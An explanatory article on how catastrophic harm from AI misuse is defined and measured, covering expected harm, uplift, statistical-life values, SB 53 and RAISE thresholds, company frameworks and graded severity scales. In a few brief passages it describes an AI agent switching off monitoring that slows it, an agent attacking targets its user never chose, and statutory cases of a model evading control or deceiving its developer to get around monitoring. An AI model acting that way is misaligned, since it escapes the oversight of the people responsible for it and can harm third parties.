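# Defining and Measuring Catastrophic Harm from AI-Enabled Misuse

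## Harm, severity and risk: the basic terms

AI-enabled misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The harm can be fraud, a break-in to a hospital's computers, a shooting or, most worrying to many researchers, an epidemic. AI companies and several legislatures now have rules that apply only when the possible harm is catastrophic. These rules need a definition of catastrophe and a way to estimate harm before it happens. People who make these estimates draw on both older studies of nuclear reactors and road safety and much newer tests of AI systems.

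Two cases give an idea of the range. In February 2026, eight victims died in an attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones later reported, without disclosing its sources, that ChatGPT had given the attacker tactical advice. In the second case, which is hypothetical, someone makes and releases a pathogen with an AI system's help, and a million people die.

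Comparing the two requires a unit of harm that covers both and a defensible estimate of the epidemic's probability. Both cases are lethal, so deaths can serve as the unit, and by that measure the epidemic is 125,000 times as bad. The probability is much harder to estimate. If it were 1 in 125,000 a year, the epidemic would kill eight people a year on average, the same as one such shooting every year. If it were 1 in 1,000, the average would be a thousand deaths a year. There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics to count, so the choice between those figures has to rest on something other than past frequency.

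### What counts as misuse

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by who or what is responsible for them. In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the AI system may work exactly as its makers designed it. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write ten thousand convincing emails. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend, as when an agent assigned to keep a company's servers running switches off the monitoring that slows it down. Accidents can happen without malice or unintended goals, as when a driverless car misreads a junction and hits a cyclist. They also distinguish systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which no single actor intends.

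Intent changes what an analyst has to count. An engineer can estimate accidents from hours of use and a failure rate, but an analyst of misuse has to ask how many people want to do harm, how often they try and what they do when a safeguard stops them. Unlike a faulty brake, a determined attacker can adapt, and may well try another AI system after one refuses.

The categories overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. For example, if a criminal sends an AI agent to break into one company's network and the agent goes on to attack others that the criminal never chose, the incident involves both misuse and misalignment. It seems reasonable to count all the damage as misuse, since none of it would have happened without the criminal's decision, but another analyst could divide it between the two categories.

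### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, in deaths, money or other damage. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI incidents, uses a similar definition from the research organisation MITRE that covers harm to individuals, organisations, the nation and society. A ransomware attack that costs a hospital $5 million has a severity of $5 million, however often such attacks happen. Likelihood is how often an event happens or how probable it is, such as three attacks a year or a 10% chance of one.

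*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them, but most analysts multiply. To calculate expected harm, they multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, usually per year, and add the results. If the hospital faces a 10% yearly chance of the $5 million attack and a 1% chance of a $50 million one, each contributes $500,000, so the hospital's expected harm is $1 million a year.

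For misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm of one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm of a success. They then add up the types. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same three factors, and give a good reason for keeping them apart: AI can affect each one differently.

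### Baseline and uplift

Much of the harm in such a sum would occur anyway; criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models could write them. The baseline is the harm, or the attackers' success rate, without the AI system in question. Uplift is the increase over the baseline that the system causes. If fraud costs a country $3 billion a year without the system and $4 billion with it, the uplift is $1 billion a year.

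*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uplift in the number of attacks, in the chance that each succeeds, and in the size and value of the victims that attackers can reach. The effects of these uplifts multiply. In a made-up baseline, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $20 million. If AI help raises attempts to 1,500, the total rises to $30 million. If it also raises the success rate to 3%, the total is $45 million. If attackers also move on to richer victims who lose $2 million each, the total is $90 million. That is 4.5 times the baseline, an uplift of $70 million, even though no single factor more than doubled.

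That figure depends heavily on the baseline. Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI. For a company deciding whether to release another model, the relevant baseline includes every model attackers can already use. If existing models had brought the harm to $80 million, the new one would add only $10 million. Both answers are correct, so an uplift figure is incomplete without its baseline.

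### Where expected harm and severity disagree

A thousand frauds a year that cost $1 million each have an expected harm of $1 billion a year. So does a single attack that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The attack, however, is 100,000 times as severe as any one fraud. If its probability were halved, its expected harm would fall below that of the frauds, but its severity would not change.

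The frauds cause roughly the same loss every year, so banks can budget for them and insurers can price them. The attack causes no loss in 99 years out of 100, and then one that could bankrupt the insurers. The difference also matters when comparing an estimate with a legal definition. Anterola and colleagues caution that their dollar figures are yearly totals, mostly from many small attacks, while the California statute they use as a benchmark counts a single incident. Losses from separate frauds therefore can't be added together to meet the statute's definition.

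Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer to describe risk as a list of scenarios, with how likely each one is and how bad it would be. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing the probability of at least a given level of damage. Expected harm is the mean of the distribution this curve describes, so it leaves out the curve's shape. They also add an "other" entry to the list for scenarios nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to estimate their probability instead of leaving them out.

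The shape of the distribution matters most when it has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Suppose that of 100 attacks, 99 kill ten people each and one kills 100,000. The average is about 1,010 deaths per attack, but someone who has seen only the 99 smaller attacks would estimate it at ten.

Waiting for data does not help much either. If the $100 billion attack has a 1% yearly chance, a decade will pass without one about 90% of the time. With a yearly chance of 0.1% that rises to 99%, and with 10% it is still 35%. A decade without an attack is therefore compatible with a hundredfold range of expected harm, from $100 million to $10 billion a year. It does count against very high estimates, because at a yearly chance of 30% only about 3% of decades would pass without an attack. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons,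 where the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. They report that data on realised harm from AI systems are otherwise scarce, so they use structured surveys of experts.

An expert who gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an event that has never happened is stating a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability" and keep the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials, which one can at least in principle count. To put degrees of belief on a common scale, they imagine a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one would have of drawing a number no higher than 632. A biologist who puts the yearly chance of the million-death epidemic at 1 in 1,000 is therefore as confident of it as of drawing one particular coupon. This comparison makes the number's meaning clear but doesn't show how much evidence supports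 it, and two biologists with different evidence can reasonably give different numbers.

### Turning deaths into dollars

Cyberattacks mostly cost money and epidemics mostly kill people, so measuring both on one scale requires converting deaths into money. The usual way is to use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to convert a small reduction in the risk of death into money. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the current value, the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge come to about $114 million and a million deaths to $14.2 trillion.

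*Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), the memorandum behind the department's method, stresses that the figure is a value for reductions in risk, not a price on life as such. In its example, a woman would pay $1,000 a year to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so her value of a statistical life is $10 million.

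The evidence comes mainly from economists' estimates of how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs than for comparable safe ones. Trottenberg and Rivkin averaged nine such studies, whose estimates ran from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars. They also told analysts to test their results at $5.2 million and $12.9 million, so even in routine use the exchange rate between deaths and dollars is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

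The conversion rests on some strong assumptions when applied to catastrophes. The department uses a single value whatever the victim's age or income and whatever the nature of the risk, so a death by murder counts the same as a death in a car crash. The underlying data come from American workers who accepted a small risk in return for pay, whereas victims of an attack never agreed to the risk. The conversion also counts a million deaths as exactly a million times as bad as one, ignoring the further effects on a society of losing so many people at once.

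Trottenberg and Rivkin assume that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, but they warn that this fails once the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. If it held for large risks, the woman in their example would pay $1 million a year to remove a one-in-ten risk of death, which hardly anyone could afford. The same problem can arise with much smaller risks. A million deaths in a world of eight billion people is a risk of 1 in 8,000 per person. Yet $14.2 trillion is about $1,775 for every person on Earth, which is more than a year's income for many people in the poorest countries.

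Analysts can also report deaths and economic damage separately instead of converting them to a single unit. Anterola and colleagues call the conversion contestable and keep their biological estimates in casualties. Kaplan and Garrick also allow deaths and property damage to be separate dimensions of the same risk. Without a conversion, however, some harms can't be ranked. For example, comparing the overall severity of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion and kills nobody with that of an attack that kills 100 people and damages nothing requires a dollar value for a life. At $14.2 million per life, the cyberattack is about seven times as bad.

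### Reference points from history

The events below give a sense of scale. AI played no part in any of them. The last column converts deaths at the current US figure and leaves out all other damage.

| Event | Recorded harm | Deaths in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 deaths | $71 million |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 deaths, excluding the hijackers | $42 billion |
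| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | More than $10 billion, by a White House estimate | None to convert |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | About 14.9 million excess deaths, by a World Health Organization estimate | $212 trillion |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | 50 to 100 million deaths, as Grey and Segerie report | $710 trillion to $1,420 trillion |

The dollar column is least informative at its two ends. At the low end, counting only the five deaths greatly understates the harm from the anthrax letters, since decontaminating buildings alone cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At the high end, $212 trillion is nearly twice the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that much to prevent anything, so the figure is better read as a sign that the method is being applied outside the range for which Trottenberg and Rivkin designed it.

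September 11 was the deadliest terrorist attack on record, and COVID-19 killed about 5,000 times as many people in two years. The hypothetical epidemic's million deaths would be roughly 340 times the toll of September 11 and a fifteenth of COVID-19's. There is ample precedent for a natural epidemic of that size, but no terrorist attack has killed so many people.

This is largely why epidemics dominate discussion of the worst cases. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks bioweapons as the new technology of greatest concern because pathogens replicate and spread, often before anyone notices. It rates AI-enabled cyberattacks as unlikely to threaten human survival on their own, though they could give attackers access to more dangerous weapons. NotPetya is only one case, but it is consistent with that judgement, since it was among the costliest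 cyberattacks ever and its recorded harm is almost entirely financial.

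## How laws, companies and researchers set the level of catastrophe

Laws, companies and researchers set different thresholds for catastrophe. The death toll of the September 11 attacks was far above the threshold in California's AI law and high enough to meet OpenAI's standard, but too low for what researchers call a global catastrophe.

The lowest figures are in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has an identical definition, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Both states started with a threshold of 100 people. The California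 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that figure in the California bill in July 2025, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives it for New York's original bill. New York lowered its threshold to 50 through amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then used California's figures in a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

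AI companies set much higher levels in their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) uses the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gave similar figures as examples in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). The third version, from February 2026, describes its upper tier for chemical and biological weapons in words, as damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) refers to additional expected harm at "severe scale" but gives no number. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to defend a figure that nobody could justify precisely, but outsiders can't check whether a given forecast reaches that scale.

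Older definitions of catastrophe were not about AI. The top impact category in the UK's National Risk Register, which the government uses to plan for emergencies, starts at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic costs. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković say that an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage is too small to be a global catastrophe and one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage is large enough. They deliberately leave the threshold between these levels vague. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sets the level at about a tenth of the world's population, which today would be some 800 million people.

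| Definition | People | Money | Money per death | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million | Disclosure and incident reports |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $10 million | Disclosure and incident reports |
| RAISE, original version | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | $10 million | Disclosure and a ban on risky releases |
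| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Court orders to block a model |
| UK National Risk Register, top category | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | About $13 million | Emergency planning |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million | Company safeguards |
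| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million | Company safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026, upper chemical and biological tier | Far beyond COVID-19 | No figure | None | Company safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Severe scale" | No figure | None | Company safeguards |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Between 10,000 and 10 million deaths | Between $10 billion and $10 trillion | $1 million | Research |

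### Do the deaths and the dollars match?

A definition that treats 50 deaths and $1 billion as alternatives implies an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, even if none was intended. The table's fourth column gives that rate. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million.

SB 53's death threshold matches its $1 billion property damage threshold fairly closely. At $14.2 million per life, $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths, so the old threshold of 100 was somewhat too high and the present 50 is somewhat too low. The match is much worse for injuries. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas Trottenberg and Rivkin value an injury of the grade they call "serious" at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.5 million at the current rate. Fifty-one such injuries come to $76 million, roughly a thirteenth of the property threshold.

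OpenAI's two figures are further apart. Two thousand deaths convert to $28 billion, while "hundreds of billions" presumably means at least $200 billion, seven times as much. The definition therefore sets a lower threshold for deaths than for money. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would not qualify, although at the government's rate it would be as bad as 7,000 deaths. OpenAI may have intended this, since many people think a life lost is worse than any sum a government would pay to avoid a small risk of losing it.

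By contrast, Bostrom and Ćirković's figures imply a value of only $1 million per death. But an American rate is arguably the wrong comparison for a worldwide disaster. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the world average would be a little over $2 million, and their book is from 2008, when prices and incomes were lower. The choice of country also matters for the UK register. Its figures of 1,000 deaths and £10 billion are almost equivalent at the American rate, but British officials value a prevented road death at between £2 million and £3 million, which puts 1,000 deaths well below £10 billion.

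### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53's definition includes headline figures, but its other clauses exclude a good deal of harm that exceeds them. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces the full text. The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a company's duties begin before anyone has been hurt. The statute sets no probability threshold for "material". Most people would probably apply the word to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, but the law contains no number that would prove a company wrong if it disagreed.

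The risk has to come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage is presumably included because someone could steal an unreleased model. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computation falls outside the definition, regardless of how many deaths it contributes to.

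The developer's activity must then "materially contribute" to the harm. This test is looser than the one in New York's first version, which, as Gluck notes, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and its actions to be a "substantial factor". Material contribution also differs from uplift. Suppose a skilled team has a 30% chance of building a weapon unaided and a 33% chance with a model's help. If the team succeeds after consulting the model at every stage, a court could well find a material contribution, even though the team would have succeeded without the model in about nine in ten such cases.

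The harm must be either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or the property damage. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Summaries often leave out the injuries. For example, a September 2025 synopsis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the level as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

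Finally, the harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" that does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

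Readers of the law disagree about the role of this list. Gluck comments that the two states define catastrophic risk "to also include additional model behaviors", which suggests that a model's escape from control would qualify on its own. The statute's grammar suggests instead that the harm must both reach the stated level and come from conduct on the list. A model that escapes its developer's control but threatens nobody is therefore not a catastrophic risk. A chatbot that helps someone plan a shooting is not one either, because a person fires the gun and guns are not among the listed weapons. An attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge would fall outside the definition even if it killed ten times as many people.

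The single-incident requirement and the list probably apply to deaths as well as property damage, because the list includes biological weapons and murder, which would be strange in a condition that applied only to property. A lawyer could still argue that they apply only to the property damage, which comes right before them in the text. Any death toll above 50 would then be enough.

A separate category, the "critical safety incident", covers smaller events that developers must report to the state within 15 days. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

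The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute, and, within limits, information that was already public. Under the California Labor Code's *§ 1107.2* (2025), a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. That section is among the law's whistleblower provisions, but the committee's September analysis treats this exclusion as part of the general definition.

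### Hard cases

Suppose a model helps 60 unconnected people, each of whom kills two others with a chemical weapon. The attacks kill 120 people in total, but SB 53's definition doesn't cover them because no single incident comes near 50 deaths. The bill's July version had broader wording, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Its threshold was higher, at 100 people, but it would still have covered one gang that carried out all 60 attacks, though probably not 60 unconnected attackers.

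This is a serious gap for misuse, because a company's single decision to release a model can lead to thousands of separate harmful incidents. By expected harm, the 60 small attacks are worse than one attack that kills 51 people. But a threshold on total harm could classify every widely used model as a catastrophic risk, which would make the category of little use. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet-crime losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that contributed to 7% of those losses would pass $1 billion within a year, and a popular model might do so just by improving ordinary fraudsters' emails.

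The statute also doesn't define "incident", so it isn't always clear what counts as one. NotPetya hit companies in dozens of countries, but most people would call it one incident because it was one piece of malicious software. The anthrax letters of 2001 went out in two batches about three weeks apart, and could be counted as one incident or two. If someone released a pathogen in five cities over five weeks and killed 20 people in each, the attacks might meet the definition only if a judge saw them as one plan rather than five crimes.

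In a second kind of case, a hacker uses a model to find weaknesses and write code, approves every step, and does $5 billion in damage. SB 53's definition excludes this attack at any size, because a human supervised it. The July version included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and by dropping "assist" the legislature removed most of what people usually mean by cyber misuse. The change also created an odd incentive to supervise attacks closely, since the same attack may fall within the definition if the hacker leaves the model running unattended. Although the threshold fell from 100 people to 50 between July and September, the committee describes the later version as narrower, the result of changes to meet opponents' concerns.

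Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, shuts down a payments network for a week. Merchants lose $2 billion in sales, and repairs cost $50 million. The conduct is on the statute's list, but the statute counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible, so deleted data and stolen cryptocurrency plausibly qualify. Lost sales are more doubtful, since a merchant never owned the money that customers didn't spend. The attack therefore probably falls below the statute's threshold, though a court could decide otherwise. The same doubt applies to NotPetya, because the $10 billion estimate of its damage combines ruined computers with halted factories and shipping. OpenAI's wording, "economic damage", covers lost sales, but its threshold is at least a hundred times too high for this attack.

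The exclusion for public information is easy to apply if the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library book. It is harder to apply when a model collects facts from forty scientific papers, puts them in order and corrects the attacker's mistakes. Each fact was public, but the assembled advice was not available in a "substantially similar form", so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The information must also be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exclusion because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. In effect, the statute's baseline is a world without foundation models. A company that measures what its next release would add to the models already on the market uses a different baseline, so it can honestly report a small uplift for a model whose risk still counts under the statute.

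### Why the levels are so far apart

Each threshold triggers a measure, and the cost of that measure affects where the threshold should be set. A measure that costs C and lowers the probability of a disaster by p is worth taking if the disaster's harm H is greater than C / p.

A disclosure law can reasonably set its threshold for catastrophe several hundred times lower than a policy that might stop a release, because reporting costs much less than cancelling a model. Suppose a safety report costs a company $1 million. It pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If cancelling a model costs its users and developer $5 billion, preventing a single $1 billion disaster would not justify it, even if that disaster were certain. Lowering the probability of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point would.

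SB 53 and RAISE both fit this pattern. The committee calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency, and under such a law a low threshold mostly adds paperwork. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reports that the original RAISE bill barred companies from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million. The stated aim of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, is transparency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The death figure fell as the consequences became milder, although the immediate reason for lowering it was to match California.

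California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a counterexample. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, a far heavier consequence than disclosure, yet its threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure was only $500 million. The burden a law places on developers therefore explains only part of where its threshold is set, and bargaining explains another part. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the thresholds as having always been a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and an industry that wants them higher.

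Companies set their levels high partly because those levels determine which few dangers get the most expensive safeguards. They handle ordinary fraud and harassment through usage rules and account bans, which don't require them to decide whether anything is catastrophic. The UK register's figure reflects what would overwhelm one country's emergency services. Bostrom and Ćirković were defining the subject of a book, and no company or official had to act if an event crossed their line, so they could leave a range of three orders of magnitude undecided, which a court can't do.

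### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft uses the same level for blocking orders that California uses for disclosure. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. Stanciuc reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded the 50-person or $1 billion level, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

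Much of the public reaction was to the numerical threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) drily remarks that killing 49 people and doing $999 million of damage apparently isn't a problem. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accuse Anthropic of letting technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts" and put a price on human life.

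This criticism is a little unfair. Any numerical threshold excludes cases just below it, and this one applies to what a model might do, so a court could act without waiting for 50 deaths. Moving the threshold would also change few decisions, because a model that could help kill 51 people in one attack could almost certainly help kill 49. The single-incident requirement, which the draft shares with SB 53, is a better target for criticism. It means the government would have no grounds for a blocking order against a model that contributed to a thousand separate killings.

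The conditions attached to the number probably matter more than the number itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of not issuing one.

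"Imminent" may be the hardest condition to meet in a case of misuse. Before a release, no outside attacker has the model, so officials will seldom have a plot, a target or a date to show a judge. They will have test results suggesting that an unknown user could one day use the model to build a weapon. If a court required more evidence than that, it could rarely block a model before release, when blocking it would do the most good.

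Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, makes the main case for a high bar in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He also accepts that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already made both points, calling for a blocking mechanism with safeguards against its misuse. An official without such safeguards could threaten a company's main product over an unrelated dispute, and a mistaken order would deprive millions of users of a useful tool.

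Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously. Mowshowitz says the government can already halt a model in practice, and that it did so with Anthropic's Fable 5 in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. Mowshowitz would prefer a formal power to block a model first, with a quick court challenge afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. Cimino had compared the draft's procedure to how urgent workplace and chemical hazards are handled. Mowshowitz replies that under workplace-safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

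Comparing costs gives some support to a temporary order. If a month's delay costs $50 million, the order is worth imposing when it lowers the chance of a $1 billion incident by five percentage points, but preventing that incident could never justify a $5 billion cancellation. A severity threshold also does little to prevent abuse, since an official acting in bad faith can claim 51 deaths as easily as 49. Rules on evidence, time limits and appeals would protect a company better, and could do so even if the threshold were set lower.

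Cimino defended the figures as "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and said they would not limit companies' liability or the government's other powers, but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws, which is also disputed and also affects the threshold. According to Hashim, the draft would displace SB 53 and RAISE and would never let the Commerce Department set its own standard for a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. California's own threshold is not much easier to change, because SB 53's yearly review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not the 50 people or the $1 billion.

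## Scales that grade severity, including damage to institutions

A single threshold sorts events into two groups. Under SB 53's death threshold, an attack that kills 60 people counts the same as one that kills 60 million, while one that kills 40 falls below it. A graded scale has several thresholds, so it can put the first two attacks in different groups. It also suits an analyst who is fairly confident that an attack would kill thousands of people but can't say whether it would kill two thousand or nine thousand.

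Most such scales are ordinal, which means that their levels, unlike deaths or dollars, have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 4 isn't twice as bad as level 2, and on some scales it is thousands of times as bad. This makes averages hard to interpret. If half the attacks in a group are at level 3 and half at level 4, the average is 3.5. A group with three-eighths of its attacks at level 1 and five-eighths at level 5 has the same average but is far more dangerous.

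*AI Harmonics* argues for ordinal levels on the grounds that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary. For example, curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, often gave the same incident different ratings. The framework ranks harms by level and then computes how concentrated each type of harm is. Political and physical harms had the highest concentrations. However, on ranked data, the framework's index is a linear transformation of an index based on average rank, so it still treats every step between levels as the same size.

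### Six levels from Fibonacci numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An assessor traces a path from something an AI system can do to the harm that might follow, then picks one of six Harm Severity Levels (HSL) and a band of likelihood. The number of deaths at the top of each level comes from a formula:

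HSL(n) = Round(F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7))

Here n is the level and F(k) is the kth Fibonacci number. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on), and the eighth is 21. The first level therefore ends at 21 deaths and the second at 21 × 34 = 714. The table below compares the formula's results with the minimum figures Wisakanto and colleagues give for each level.

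| Level | Upper bound from the formula | Stated minimum deaths | Stated minimum damage | Damage per death | Example events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 21 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 21 × 34 = 714 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | September 11, Hurricane Katrina |
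| 4, devastating | 39,270 × 89 = about 3.5 million | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million × 144 = about 500 million | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million × 233 = about 117 billion | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | A third world war |

The death ranges follow the formula, since each level starts roughly where the one below it ends. The top level's upper bound is about 14 times the world's population, so in practice that level ends at human extinction. Most of the examples also fit their levels, including September 11, with 2,977 deaths. One exception is level 5, whose pandemic example is "worse than Covid-19", although COVID-19 itself, with 14.9 million excess deaths, falls well inside that level.

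The money column is less consistent. Four of the levels imply $10 million per death, a little below the US government's $14.2 million. At that rate level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the stated $40 billion is probably a slip. Elsewhere Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate level 4 with $500 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina, an example of level 3, did roughly $125 billion of damage, well above the stated threshold for level 4. An assessor using the table would grade a $50 billion cyberattack "devastating", although the $10 million rate would make it "severe". At the same rate level 6 would have to start at $5,000 trillion, around ten times the world's household wealth, so the stated $400 trillion may be a deliberate cap. The figures for lost jobs contain a clearer mistake, because level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year and level 4 at 12 million.

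The levels are so wide that some mismatched death and dollar thresholds in legal and company definitions fall in the same level. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion are both in level 2. OpenAI's thresholds of 2,000 deaths and $200 billion are both in level 3 once the error is corrected, even though they are seven times apart at the government's rate for converting deaths to dollars. The level 1 label, "marginal", is a harsh description of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which falls in that level with eight victims.

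### Does the spacing matter?

Wisakanto and colleagues say they chose the starting point to give practical levels. They justify the widening gaps by arguing that AI's effects can cascade through society, from a local incident to a global threat. Cascades may explain why some harms become enormous, but not why one level spans a factor of 34 and the next a factor of 55.

A simpler scale would divide the range from one death to eight billion into six levels, each spanning a factor of about 45. The levels would start at 1, 45, 2,000, 89,000, 4 million and 180 million deaths. No boundary would be more than three times higher or lower than it is now. The Fibonacci numbers make little practical difference, except that they make the levels narrower at the bottom, where there are many past events to compare, and wider near the top. On the current scale, an epidemic that killed 4 million people would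 get the same grade as one that killed 400 million, which is a drawback for anyone concerned mainly with the worst cases.

Wisakanto and colleagues make a better case for using wide bands at all. They think exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false sense of precision, and that it is more honest to choose an order of magnitude. But the range becomes much wider when an assessor multiplies a severity band by a likelihood band. A level 5 event with a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 could have from 3,500 to 5 million expected deaths.

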